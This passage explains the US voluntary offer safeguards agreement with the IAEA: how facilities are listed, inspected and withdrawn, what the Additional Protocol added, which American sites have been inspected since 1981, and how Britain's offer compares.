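The government responded by creating the Interagency Steering Group for International Safeguards, which handled policy. Below it, a working group monitored how the agreement was operating, and a negotiating team settled the detailed arrangements with the IAEA. The State Department chaired all three. According to the NRC's *International Safeguards*, the regulator passes companies' accounting reports to the IAEA, helps negotiate terms between the two, and sits on the steering group. In 1994 the government reorganised these groups under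 a committee chaired by the American ambassador to the IAEA.

The Senate also wanted Congress to stay informed, so the first section of its resolution required the president to provide certain "notifications and explanations." Decades later, President Donald Trump delegated this duty to the secretary of state in *Delegation of Authority to Submit to the Congress the Notifications and Explanations*.

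Carter ratified the agreement on 31 July 1980, but it could not enter into force until the United States notified the IAEA that it had met its constitutional and statutory requirements. The United States also had to supply the list of eligible facilities when the agreement entered into force, so officials first had to decide which sites to exclude for national security reasons. The agreement entered into force on 9 December, and Carter proclaimed it on 31 December.

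## What may inspectors do under the agreement, and what may the United States withhold?

Once the IAEA has selected an American plant, its inspectors have almost the same rights there as at a similar plant in Japan or Germany. But the United States decides which plants the IAEA may choose from, and it can take a plant, or the uranium inside it, out of safeguards without giving a reason. The Additional Protocol of 2009 requires American companies to report more and lets inspectors visit more places, but it also lets the government withhold more on grounds of national security.

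### Who decides which plants are open

Article 1 of the agreement covers "all facilities within the United States" except those "associated with activities with direct national security significance". A facility can be a reactor, a plant that processes or stores nuclear material, or any other place that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram". Material closer to weapons grade counts for more in this unit. For plutonium, the number of effective kilograms equals the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it equals the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so one effective kilogram is 625 kg of uranium at 4% enrichment but about 1.2 kg at 90%.

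The agreement does not define "direct national security significance". The words "associated with" widen the exclusion further, because a civilian plant might be excluded because of a military customer or neighbour. The United States alone decides such cases, since Article 1 lets it add and remove facilities "as it deems appropriate".

According to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, the NRC nominates a commercial plant for the list once a company has applied for a licence to build it. Federal agencies then check whether the plant has any national security role. If it has none, the State Department sends the updated list to Congress, and then to the IAEA if Congress does not object. The IAEA takes no part in the review and has no right to see what the agencies left out.

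Article 2 gives the IAEA the "right" to apply safeguards at the facilities on the list, whereas the model agreement in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* gives it a "right and obligation". Because the American text omits the obligation, the IAEA can inspect very few American plants or none at all without breaking the agreement. The preamble also encourages restraint by stating that the IAEA should spend no more than the agreement's purpose requires.

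The United States also has some influence over the IAEA's choice. The two sides must agree on how selection will follow the Article 2(c) rule on treating similar American companies alike, and the United States can request talks under Article 80 if it thinks inspectors are concentrating too heavily on particular plants. Neither clause gives it an explicit veto, but it can achieve much the same result by removing a plant from the list.

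### Inside a selected plant

Under Article 3(c), inspectors follow the same procedures as in non-nuclear-weapon states. They start with ad hoc inspections, which check the plant's opening inventory while the two sides work out detailed arrangements. Routine inspections then cover the plant's records and agreed "strategic points", such as the places where operators weigh or sample material. Inspectors may not go elsewhere in the plant during these routine inspections. The IAEA must give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at reactors and most other plants. It may carry out some routine inspections without notice.

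The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if the United States reports a possible loss or if the IAEA thinks its own information is inadequate. Inspectors then need American consent to go beyond the usual places, but the IAEA can take a refusal to its Board or to arbitration. Under federal regulations (eCFR), inspectors get access to additional places only where the NRC and other agencies find it necessary.

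Several clauses protect trade secrets. The IAEA must take "every precaution" to keep commercial information confidential, and under Article 5 it needs a decision by its Board and the consent of the United States to publish even summary figures. Article 8 limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs. The United States can insist that inspectors read sensitive design documents on American premises, so no copy goes to Vienna. If part of a production process is secret, the United States can ask for a separate material balance area around it. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that area without having to study the process inside.

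The United States may reject any proposed inspector and send its own officials along on visits. These protections have counterparts in the model agreement, so a Japanese fuel manufacturer can have them too. The United States has since added its own rule, *22 USC 8162*, which bars inspectors who are nationals of countries it has designated as sponsors of terrorism.

Under Article 14, each side pays its own costs. The IAEA pays for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors request, but it covers a plant's extraordinary expenses only if it agreed to beforehand. The model agreement sets the same terms for the IAEA's other members. An American company whose plant is selected therefore bears the burden of preparing reports, providing escorts and finding room for the IAEA's equipment.

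### How a plant or its uranium can leave

Under Article 34, the United States may remove any facility from the list at any time. If the IAEA has selected the facility, the United States must normally give the IAEA advance notice, stating the removal date and the quantity and composition of the nuclear material inside. The article sets no minimum notice period and does not require a reason. In "exceptional circumstances", which the article does not define, the United States may remove the facility without advance notice.

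The United States can also leave the plant on the list and remove only the material. Article 12 requires advance notice only for material going to an American destination that is not on the list, so material can go to another listed plant without it. If the IAEA has not selected that plant, safeguards on the material end, and the IAEA may learn of the move only from the next monthly report.

The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation says these rights come from the terms of the American offer. President Johnson had not offered any new disarmament commitment, such as a ban on moving safeguarded uranium into the weapons programme.

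### Why inspectors look for "withdrawal"

The inspectors' stated objective therefore had to change. Article 28 of the American agreement replaces the model agreement's "diversion" with "withdrawal, other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". It also omits the aim of deterrence, since the IAEA had no reason to deter the United States from doing something it was free to do.

Inspectors look for the same evidence in the United States as in other countries, such as a broken seal or an unexplained shortage. In the United States, though, a truthful notice is enough to resolve the issue, so inspections mainly test the accuracy of US reports and notices.

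The rules on breaches also differ. Under the model agreement, the IAEA's Board can act on a doubt that inspectors cannot resolve. Under Article 18 of the American agreement, the Board must first determine that the United States has broken the agreement. It may then call on the United States to remedy the breach, and can report the matter beyond the IAEA only if the United States fails to do so within a reasonable time. If the case reached the UN Security Council, the United States could veto any resolution against it.

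Article 17 lets the Board call for urgent action while a dispute is still going on. Either side can take most other disputes to a panel of three arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. In principle the IAEA could use arbitration to argue that the United States had excluded a plant with no real link to national security, but its case would be weak because the agreement lets the United States decide what goes on the list.

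Article 22 prevents the United States from withdrawing everything. Older agreements obliged the country to keep certain material under IAEA safeguards. The article suspends safeguards under those agreements, provided that the material under safeguards in the United States is always "at least equivalent in amount and composition" to what they would have covered. The United States could therefore withdraw plutonium needed to meet this condition only if equivalent plutonium was under safeguards elsewhere in the country. The minimum could be very small. One such obligation covered two kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA met it in 1981 by selecting a disused research reactor.

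The agreement lasts as long as the United States belongs to the NPT, with an exception that the model agreement lacks. Under Article 26, either side can ask for changes to ensure that the agreement still serves its original purpose, and if they cannot agree on the changes, either can end the agreement on six months' notice. Japan, which has no such exception, would have to leave the NPT to end its agreement.

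### One fuel plant in two countries

To see how these rules work together, suppose the imaginary fuel plant from the accounting example is in the United States and has been on the list for years. It holds about 10,000 kg of uranium, enriched to 4%.

On 10 March the IAEA selects the plant for full safeguards. According to the NRC, the two sides will already have discussed whether selecting this plant would serve the IAEA's purpose. The United States has 45 days, until 24 April, to send design information. The company and the regulator fill in a questionnaire about the plant's layout, how uranium moves through it and how the operator keeps accounts. They leave out anything classified, and federal agencies decide how to provide commercially sensitive details securely. By 30 April the United States must also report how much nuclear material the plant held at the end of March.

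The IAEA then proposes a plan for the plant, similar to its plans for fuel plants abroad. The plan may require the company to divide the site into accounting areas that differ from those in American regulations. The company has to provide office space, cabinets and places for the IAEA's equipment. Ad hoc inspections continue until the two sides sign a "facility attachment", which sets out how inspections at the plant will work. The agreement calls for "every effort" to finish the attachment within 90 days, but the first three plants, selected in early 1981, did not get theirs until early 1982.

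Article 78 limits how much routine inspection the plant can receive. The owner's 10,000 kg of uranium equals 16 effective kilograms, because 10,000 × 0.04² = 16. For a plant of this kind, the yearly maximum is 100 inspector-days plus 0.4 of a day for each effective kilogram:

100 + (0.4 × 16) = 106.4 inspector-days

Two inspectors could therefore spend about 53 working days a year at the plant. They would begin each visit with a meeting to explain what they wanted to do, and NRC staff would be present throughout the visit.

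Two years later the US government wants the plant to make fuel for the navy. It notifies the IAEA that the plant will leave the list on 1 September and states how much uranium is inside. From that date, inspectors have no right to enter, and the IAEA removes the uranium from its inventory of safeguarded material. If inspectors had found an unexplained shortage in August, the Board could still ask whether the United States had broken the agreement before the removal, but the inspectors could not return to the plant to look for the cause.

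If the same plant were in Japan, it would be under safeguards without having to be selected. Its operator would have to supply design information before any uranium arrived, and would then face the same accounting rules and the same limit of 106 inspector-days. In Germany, Euratom inspectors would also be involved. There would be no list from which the government could remove the plant at the owner's request to end safeguards. Even if the plant closed, its uranium would stay under safeguards until the IAEA agreed that it was used up or beyond recovery, or until another country took responsibility for it. The government could use uranium in a submarine reactor under the arrangement described earlier, but safeguards would resume once the uranium returned to peaceful use.

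| | United States | Japan or Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under safeguards | Those the IAEA selects from the American list | All that hold nuclear material for peaceful use |
| What inspectors try to detect | Withdrawal without proper notice | Diversion to weapons or unknown purposes |
| Taking a plant out | At any time, normally with advance notice | Not while it holds nuclear material |
| Using the material in weapons | Permitted once it has left safeguards | Forbidden |
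| When the IAEA's Board can act | After finding a breach of the agreement | When inspectors cannot rule out diversion |
| Ending the agreement | Six months' notice if talks on changes fail | Only by leaving the NPT |

If the IAEA selects the American plant, its owner bears much the same burden as the Japanese owner, as Johnson promised. But that burden lasts only until either side ends the selection, while the Japanese owner bears it for as long as its plant operates. The agreement makes inspections equally demanding wherever they take place, but it does not require the IAEA to inspect American companies as often as their competitors.

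### What the Additional Protocol added

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while under IAEA safeguards. Those safeguards tracked declared material well but were much weaker at finding what a government had hidden. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol that required states to report far more and gave inspectors access to more places.

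The negotiations followed the pattern of 1967. Secretary of State Colin Powell said in the State Department's 2002 analysis of the American version that many non-nuclear-weapon states had urged the United States to accept the new measures too. It agreed, subject to a national security exclusion, and signed on 12 June 1998. Powell called the signature a "significant factor" in many governments' early decisions to accept the protocol, though he was asking for the Senate's approval at the time and had reason to emphasise the benefits. By March 2002, 61 states had signed protocols, but the United States was still years from applying its own, so any influence came from its promise to do so.

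The United States took more than ten years to put the protocol into effect. President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate in May 2002, and the Senate consented in March 2004. Congress passed the necessary legislation in 2006, and the protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009.

The Additional Protocol covers parts of the industry that the 1977 agreement does not. These include uranium mines, ore processing, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of nuclear equipment (NRC, 2008). The United States must also report exports and imports of specialised equipment, and its approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years. If the IAEA has selected a facility, the United States must describe every building on the site.

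Most of these reporting duties apply whether or not the IAEA has selected anything. A company that makes centrifuge parts, for example, always has to report that work. The protocol therefore spreads paperwork across American industry much more evenly than the 1977 agreement does, which is closer to what Australia and other governments asked for in the early 1970s.

Inspectors may also make short-notice visits, known as "complementary access". They must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours to see another building on a site they are already inspecting. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the same periods for non-nuclear-weapon states. The protocol forbids the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically" in any country, so the agency must have a specific purpose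 for each visit.

### The wider national security exclusion

The 1977 agreement excludes facilities, while the protocol lets the United States refuse access to activities of direct national security significance and to "locations or information associated with such activities", as quoted in the NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The government can therefore declare a site but withhold a building, a document or a particular type of test, at its sole discretion. The State Department's analysis says, for example, that the United States would not let inspectors take environmental samples at current or former weapons production sites. Such samples can contain microscopic traces of material handled there years earlier.

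The exclusion also limits what the United States declares. The United States said it would declare only unclassified activities to which it could give inspectors enough access to check what it had reported. It also told the IAEA to consider only civil activities when judging whether a declaration was complete. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, inspectors use complementary access to look for undeclared nuclear work. The United States openly does nuclear work that it does not declare, and according to the State Department's analysis, the IAEA "knows and accepts" this.

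The United States told the IAEA that it expected visits to American sites to help inspectors work more effectively in non-nuclear-weapon states, or to improve their ability to find secret activities there. Such a visit could give inspectors useful practice, but it could not show that the United States had no hidden programme.

When the government does allow a visit, it can use "managed access" to control what inspectors see. Staff may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers or restrict the inspectors' instruments. In exceptional cases, they may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. Any country with an additional protocol can use managed access to protect trade secrets, safety or information that would help others build weapons, but only nuclear-weapon states can also use it to protect their own weapons work. Managed access can also help inspectors, because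 it can let them into a civilian laboratory on a military site when the government would otherwise keep them out completely.

The U.S. Code's *22 USC 8121* also bars complementary access without the government's authorisation. Officials from the Environmental Protection Agency and two workplace safety agencies may not join a visit to private premises, presumably so that companies need not fear a domestic inspection at the same time. The U.S. Code's *Title 22* requires the government to give Congress 60 days' notice before changing the American declaration and to explain each addition and removal.

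### Declarations and visits since 2009

President Barack Obama sent Congress the first list of sites and activities on 5 May 2009. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) reported that the Government Printing Office promptly published it, although it was marked "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive" by the IAEA's classification. Federal agencies had already reviewed the list to keep out information of direct national security significance. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, argued in *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017) that other governments should let the IAEA publish their own lists. By the end of August that year, the American list had disappeared from the printing office's website, though copies remained elsewhere.

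The United States updates its declaration by 15 May each year and reports exports of specialised equipment every quarter. In a paper for NPT members, which the United Nations circulated before the treaty's 2015 review conference, the United States said it had declared more than 330 activities in the previous year. Robert Wood, an American diplomat, told the conference that the figure for 2014 was more than 370.

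Visits have been much rarer. In 2010 the United States hosted the first complementary access visits in any nuclear-weapon state. Wood told the 2015 review conference that there had been two since the previous one, in May 2010. These two may well have been the 2010 visits, in which case inspectors made none in the following four years. Even if they were separate, two visits in five years is very few for a country that declares hundreds of activities a year. The IAEA had little reason to make more, since it could not use them to rule out secret weapons work.

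Wood also said that the United States offered "the same transparency" about civil nuclear facilities that non-nuclear-weapon states had to provide. That fairly describes the forms American companies fill in under the protocol, but it overstates the government's obligations, because the United States can refuse inspectors access on national security grounds, while Japan and Germany cannot.

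## Which American facilities have been inspected since 1981?

The IAEA has inspected about 20 American facilities under the agreement, in two phases with different purposes. From 1981 to 1992 it mainly inspected commercial reactors and fuel plants, in rotation. From 1994 it mainly inspected sites that held highly enriched uranium or plutonium, most of it material that the United States no longer needed for weapons. By December 2020 it was still inspecting only one of those sites. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* (White-Horton and Lane, 2017) counted more than 700 inspections since 1981, or about 20 a year. DTIRP put the figure for non-nuclear-weapon states at more than 2,000 a year.

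The best record of the first phase is *Implementation of New IAEA Safeguards Measures in the United States* (Callan, 1997), a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners. It lists every licensed plant that the IAEA had selected up to then, with dates. Adding the government sites gives 19 names, close to the official total of about 20. Some companies appear under their 1997 names rather than their names at the time of the inspections.

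| Facility | What it was | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan (Oregon) and Rancho Seco (California) | Power reactors | February 1981 to April 1984 |
| Siemens | Fuel plant | March 1981 to November 1983 |
| Disused government research reactor | Plutonium store | From August 1981 |
| Combustion Engineering | Fuel plant | June 1983 to August 1985 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One 2 and San Onofre 2 (California) | Power reactors | July 1983 to December 1985 |
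| Portsmouth centrifuge plant (Ohio) | Enrichment plant | August 1983 to July 1985 |
| Turkey Point 4 (Florida) and Salem 1 (New Jersey) | Power reactors | November 1985 to January 1988 |
| Westinghouse (South Carolina) | Fuel plant | January 1986 to May 1988 |
| General Electric | Fuel plant | December 1987 to December 1990 |
| Framatome Cogema Fuels | Fuel plant | February 1989 to December 1992 |
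| Y-12 Plant, Oak Ridge (Tennessee) | Highly enriched uranium store | After September 1993; due to end in 2005 |
| Hanford (Washington) | Plutonium store | After September 1993 |
| Rocky Flats (Colorado) | Plutonium store | Planned after September 1993 |
| BWX Technologies (Virginia) | Uranium dilution | From August 1996 |
| Portsmouth gaseous diffusion plant (Ohio) | Uranium dilution | Completed July 1998 |
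| Savannah River (South Carolina) | Government storage vault | Still inspected in December 2020 |

### Reactors and fuel plants take turns

In early 1981, the IAEA selected its first three facilities for inspection from a list of more than 200. For the next seven years, it chose a different fuel plant and two different reactors roughly every two years and stopped inspecting the previous ones. *Safeguards implementation at US facilities during 1986 and 1987*, a conference paper, attributes the short inspection periods to the limited staff and money that the IAEA set aside for nuclear-weapon states.

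Rotation let the IAEA inspect more companies without inspecting more plants at once. It also fit the rule that similar American companies should receive similar treatment. Five fuel manufacturers each took a turn, so none was inspected permanently while its domestic competitors were not. The turns lasted between 26 and 46 months, and the last was the longest.

Most reactor owners never had a reactor inspected. The IAEA inspected six power reactors in the whole period, whereas the NRC's list for 2018 shows 99 in operation. The low coverage mattered less for the complaint about trade, since reactor owners rarely compete with foreign utilities.

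The IAEA chose to inspect reactors that used fuel from the plants it was inspecting. In 1986 and 1987, the Westinghouse plant in Columbia, South Carolina, made the fuel assemblies for the two reactors under inspection, Salem 1 and Turkey Point 4. Inspectors could therefore compare the plant's shipping records with the reactors' receiving records.

The number of selected facilities rose sharply in 1983 because the IAEA selected new facilities before earlier selections ended. Callan's dates and those for the Portsmouth centrifuge plant put the number at seven or more between August and November of that year, about 3.5% of the list. American officials and the IAEA began holding review meetings in June 1983. The first dealt mainly with accounting reports and the IAEA's statements on its inspections, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1985).

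Fuel manufacturers had to report to the IAEA even when they were not being inspected. In early 1982 the IAEA chose two fuel plants for the Reporting Protocol, a lighter regime that required accounts but no routine inspections. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, by the end of 1984 every commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors was under either full safeguards or the Protocol. Callan noted in 1997 that all of them were then reporting in the same way as when inspectors had been visiting. For this one industry, the United States came close to what Australia and others had asked for in the early 1970s, because every manufacturer bore some burden continuously and only the inspections rotated.

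The IAEA had no power reactor under selection after January 1988, but it continued to inspect fuel plants until December 1992. That order fits its promise to concentrate on plants that were sensitive in international competition, although a shortage of money may have mattered more. DTIRP says that budget constraints kept the IAEA from selecting any American facility between 1990 and 1993. The two fuel plants still under selection in 1990 had been chosen earlier.

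### The centrifuge plant at Portsmouth

The Portsmouth centrifuge plant was the hardest American facility to inspect without exposing secrets. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas very fast. The heavier uranium atoms collect near the wall, and the lighter ones, which sustain a chain reaction, can be drawn off nearer the centre. Each machine separates them only slightly, so operators connect many with pipes into a "cascade", which passes the gas from one stage to the next.

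The same enrichment machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator connects them in a cascade and runs it. Inspectors who stay outside the cascade hall can weigh the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave, but they might miss a cascade that was enriching undeclared uranium to a much higher level. If they go inside, they may see how the machines work, and that information is valuable to commercial rivals and to governments that want the bomb. Around 1980 the IAEA had long experience with power reactors but none with enrichment plants.

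In November 1980 six holders of centrifuge technology joined the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to find an acceptable safeguards method. One American paper for the project, *Selection of potential IAEA inspection strategies involving cascade access at the Portsmouth* plant, examined strategies that gave inspectors different degrees of access to the cascades.

The project concluded on 4 February 1983. Inspectors would do most of their work outside the cascade halls but would also have "limited-frequency unannounced access" to them. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, called this the best solution for commercial centrifuge plants in NPT states. He was not a neutral judge, because he worked for the American arms control agency, which had taken part in the safeguards negotiations from the start.

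Limiting the number of visits reduces what inspectors can learn about the centrifuges. Because the visits are unannounced, an operator producing highly enriched uranium cannot count on having time to stop and hide the evidence. Inspectors can find that evidence by testing the pipes between the centrifuges, without understanding how the centrifuges work.

*Application of the Limited Frequency-Unannounced Access Strategy Measurement Technology in Gas Centrifuge Plants* (Swindle, 1985) describes an instrument that an American safeguards programme developed for this test. It measures gamma rays from a cascade's main pipes and can establish whether the gas inside is enriched above 20%, the usual threshold for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can use the result to check whether the operator is keeping to its declaration, but they learn very little about how its machines are built.

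The United States put the Portsmouth plant on the eligible list in July 1983, and the IAEA selected it in August, six months after the project had finished. Inspectors then had limited-frequency unannounced access to the cascade halls. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, a conference paper, records the view that the approach should apply equally to all holders of the technology. By opening Portsmouth, the United States accepted the same access that it wanted foreign manufacturers to accept.

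Inspectors visited Portsmouth for less than two years. The Department of Energy cancelled the centrifuge project in June 1985, removed the nuclear material in July and took the plant off the list. The visits showed that a government could admit inspectors to a secret technology on terms agreed in advance, but not whether those terms would protect secrets, or catch a determined cheat, over the life of a large working plant. URENCO USA in New Mexico, the licensed centrifuge plant that operates in the United States today, was sending accounts to the IAEA in December 2020 but had no routine inspections.

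### Surplus weapons material

In September 1993 President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would place nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation says the purpose was to show that the United States was dismantling its weapons openly and irreversibly. The 1967 offer had excluded activities of direct national security significance, but inspectors would now visit sites that had been central to the weapons programme.

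The first materials were highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 Plant in Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford. The government also planned to include plutonium at Rocky Flats, but that site was not among the four that DTIRP later described as under monthly inspection. The four were Oak Ridge, Hanford, Savannah River and the BWX plant in Lynchburg, Virginia.

According to *Implementation of International Inspections in the United States*, a conference paper, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary promised in September 1996 to make another 26 tonnes of material available for inspection over three years. A year later her successor, Federico Peña, added 52 tonnes to the offer.

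Inspecting a store could not alone make disarmament irreversible, because the United States kept its right to withdraw the material. A government that wanted to rebuild its arsenal would have faced a political obstacle rather than a physical one, since it would have had to announce a withdrawal to the IAEA or break the agreement.

Diluting the uranium creates a physical obstacle. In "down-blending", a plant mixes highly enriched uranium with uranium of much lower enrichment until the product is suitable for power reactors. Suppose a plant wants to turn 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% into fuel at 4%, using natural uranium, which is 0.711% enriched. The amount of natural uranium it needs is:

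(90 − 4) ÷ (4 − 0.711) = 26.1 kg

The result is about 27 kg of reactor-grade uranium. Limits on inspection are set in effective kilograms, and by that measure the material falls from 0.81 to about 0.04. A government would have to enrich it again to use it in a bomb.

The IAEA verified two down-blending operations in the United States. It finished checking the one at the Portsmouth gaseous diffusion plant, an older enrichment plant, in July 1998. The other, at the BWX plant, diluted uranium from Project Sapphire, which moved highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to the United States in 1994. That material had never been part of the American arsenal, so inspecting it served non-proliferation more than American disarmament.

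Inspections of the surplus material did not raise the problem of cost that had troubled the negotiators in the early 1970s. According to DTIRP, the United States began to reimburse the IAEA for its expenses when inspections resumed in 1994. The IAEA could therefore inspect American stores without taking money from inspections elsewhere or charging its other members.

This second phase accounts for a large part of the inspection total. Monthly visits to four sites come to 48 inspections a year, more than twice the average since 1981. Ten years at that pace would make up 480 of the 700 or more inspections. The total is a poor measure of the burden on American companies because many of the inspections were at government storage sites, which sold nothing and had no foreign competitors.

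The NRC now gives three usual reasons for choosing an American facility: it takes part in international commerce, it can help the IAEA improve its methods for use in other countries, or the US government has asked for inspections to serve a non-proliferation aim. Only the first directly addresses the 1967 complaint. *Technology Development for the US/DOE CRWMS*, a paper by Case and Sanders on American nuclear waste storage, says that the IAEA had generally chosen facilities where it could test new or advanced techniques.

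### Twelve licensed facilities or thirteen?

The NRC gives inconsistent counts of the licensed facilities that the IAEA has inspected. Three of its web pages give 12 and a fourth gives 13, although the agency last revised all four on 2 December 2020. Neither count includes government sites such as Hanford.

The page with the higher figure lists six power reactors, five fuel plants and two down-blending projects. Callan's 1997 list has the same reactors and fuel plants but only one down-blending site, the BWX plant, so the disagreement seems to be about the second project. If both projects took place at one plant, the 13 entries would cover only 12 facilities. Alternatively, the second project might be the one at the Portsmouth gaseous diffusion plant. The NRC regulated that plant under a certificate instead of a licence, so one official could have counted it and another left it out.

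On either count, the IAEA had inspected about one in twenty of the licensed facilities on the list. According to the page that puts the count at 13, all the inspections took place between 1980 and 2005. According to another page, the IAEA has selected no licensed facility for inspection since 2010.

### The list and the inspections today

According to the NRC's most recent overall figures, from December 2020, close to 300 facilities were eligible, one was under inspection and four only reported. The inspected site is the K-Area Material Storage vault at Savannah River, where the Department of Energy stores plutonium. DTIRP had earlier described the safeguarded material at Savannah River as highly enriched uranium, so the site's role may have changed as the government consolidated its stocks.

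| Date | Eligible facilities | Inspected | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1981 | More than 200 | 3 | At most 1.5% |
| Autumn 1983 | About 200 | At least 7 | About 3.5% |
| Before the end of 2005 | More than 250 | 4 | About 1.6% |
| December 2020 | Close to 300 | 1 | About 0.3% |

The share has fallen to about a fifth of its level in 1981, but the length of the list is a weak guide to how much the IAEA could usefully inspect. The licensed part of the list, in NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018), has 249 entries:

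| Type of facility | Entries |
|---|---|
| Power reactors, operating or shut down | 113 |
| Power reactors under construction or only licensed | 12 |
| Research and test reactors | 30 |
| Spent-fuel stores | 75 |
| Conversion plants | 3 |
| Fuel plants | 4 |
| Enrichment plants | 1 |
| Other | 11 |

Ten of the entries were for power reactors that nobody was building at the time. Another 14 reactors had shut down. Many of the spent-fuel stores are next to reactors that have their own entries.

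The four plants that report under the Protocol are the only ones on the 2018 list that make fuel or enrich uranium for commercial power reactors. Three make fuel: Framatome in Richland, Washington; Westinghouse in Columbia, South Carolina; and Global Nuclear Fuel in Wilmington, North Carolina. The fourth, URENCO USA, enriches uranium. The only other fuel plant on the list made fuel for research reactors and was being dismantled. According to the NRC, the reports help the IAEA follow nuclear material that moves from the United States to other countries.

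Even these plants are not entirely open to selection. Under the national security exclusion, the list leaves out the parts of the Westinghouse plant that work on rods for producing tritium, a gas used in nuclear warheads, and the laser enrichment work at the Wilmington plant.

### The cost of reporting

The NRC asks for public comment every few years when it renews its authority to collect the information the agreement requires. PRIA's *US-IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Paper Trail Extended* (2025), an online summary of the NRC's notice of 12 December 2025, gives an estimate of 10 respondents and 3,234 hours of work a year. The NRC released the papers for the next stage of the renewal, *OMB 30 day FRN Package for renewal of 10 CFR Part 75* (2026), on 20 May 2026.

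The average is 323 hours per respondent, or about eight working weeks. The national total is roughly the work of one and a half full-time employees.

About six of the ten respondents are unrelated to the 1967 offer. They hold nuclear material in American territories in the Caribbean, such as Puerto Rico, which come under a separate safeguards agreement linked to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. They got new reporting rules after an amendment took effect in July 2018, according to *Bringing IAEA Safeguards in the United States into the 21st Century*. That leaves about four respondents, which matches the number of plants reporting under the Protocol in 2020.

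The burden on those four plants is probably well above the average, since a fuel plant records far more transactions than a small holder of nuclear material. If the Caribbean respondents needed almost no time, each plant would spend about 800 hours a year, or 20 working weeks. That is a noticeable but small amount of work for a large factory, and it does not include the disruption of regular inspections. The NRC has little freedom to reduce the reporting burden. NRC's *Final Supporting Statement* for an earlier renewal explained that the agreement fixes the reporting times.

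### Advanced reactors

New reactor designs are obvious candidates for selection, because the IAEA promised in 1976 to favour facilities of advanced design. *Advanced Reactor Safeguards* (Garrett, Garrett and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Department of Energy, told American designers that their reactors could come under IAEA safeguards if they were exported or if the IAEA selected them in the United States. It treated selection as a possibility to plan for and named no reactor that the IAEA had chosen.

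The NRC's December 2025 estimate of ten respondents also suggests that no licensed advanced reactor had entered the system by then, because the four existing plants and the six or so Caribbean holders already account for all ten. This evidence is indirect, since the figures are estimates and would not include the Department of Energy's own reactors. It also cannot rule out a private proposal from either side.

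The IAEA would gain most from access to a molten-salt reactor, whose fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid. It has inspected sodium-cooled reactors and reactors fuelled with small spheres, or "pebbles", in countries including Japan, Germany and China, but as Garrett and colleagues note, it has no experience of verifying molten-salt reactors. Inspectors would have to measure the liquid fuel, as they measure material at a fuel plant, instead of counting it. The IAEA could develop methods at an American reactor of this kind before manufacturers sold the design abroad, much as it did for centrifuges at Portsmouth. Designers who leave room for the IAEA's instruments from the start would also avoid expensive changes later.

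## Did the other nuclear-weapon states make the same offer?

The other four nuclear-weapon states also concluded voluntary offer agreements, but only Britain offered as much as the United States, putting forward its whole civilian nuclear industry apart from national security exclusions. Britain announced its offer two days after Johnson's speech, and its agreement took effect in August 1978, more than two years before the American one. The French, Soviet and Chinese agreements followed in 1981, 1985 and 1989, and covered only the plants or material that each government chose to name.

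### Britain

Britain had probably shown that it was willing to join well before Johnson spoke, since allied diplomats were already discussing an "Anglo-American" offer in September 1967. According to Hansard (1967), the record of parliamentary debates, Foreign Office minister Frederick Mulley announced the British offer to the House of Commons on 4 December. He said it was meant to help the treaty negotiations.

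Mulley attached the same condition as Johnson. Britain would accept safeguards once they were in effect in the non-nuclear-weapon states, subject to exclusions "for national security reasons only". When a member of parliament asked which plants the offer covered, Mulley replied that identifying them would have to wait. He could give no assurance that the Soviet Union or China would also accept safeguards, and he thought France probably would not. He hoped that the other nuclear powers that signed the treaty would follow Britain's example. France did not sign, but its safeguards agreement entered into force almost four years before that of the Soviet Union, a signatory.

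Britain, by then a member of Euratom, signed its agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in September 1976. The agreement entered into force on 14 August 1978 and was the first with any nuclear-weapon state, according to *BREXATOM* (2019), a paper on Britain's departure from Euratom. Von Baeckmann, an adviser at the IAEA, wrote in *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988) that Britain signed when it did because several non-nuclear-weapon states with large nuclear industries had concluded their own agreements by 1976, so "the time had come to honour the promises". His account supports the view that London and Washington both waited for their main competitors to accept safeguards.

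Britain needed a new agreement because it was leaving Euratom. It signed one in 2018 and brought it into force on 31 December 2020. The text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2024), still gives the 1967 reason for the offer, which was to show other countries that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

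The current British terms are stricter than the American ones in three ways. Britain may remove a plant or its material only for national security reasons, while the United States may remove a plant for any reason. The IAEA has both the right and the obligation to apply safeguards at the British plants it selects. The IAEA's Board of Governors can also act against Britain without first finding a breach.

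If a camera at a British plant failed and inspectors could not establish what happened to the uranium during the outage, the Board could tell Britain to remedy the situation. The Board would need no grounds beyond the IAEA's inability to verify that the uranium had stayed in civilian use. Britain could still take the plant out of safeguards if it was willing to cite national security, because it judges for itself what national security requires.

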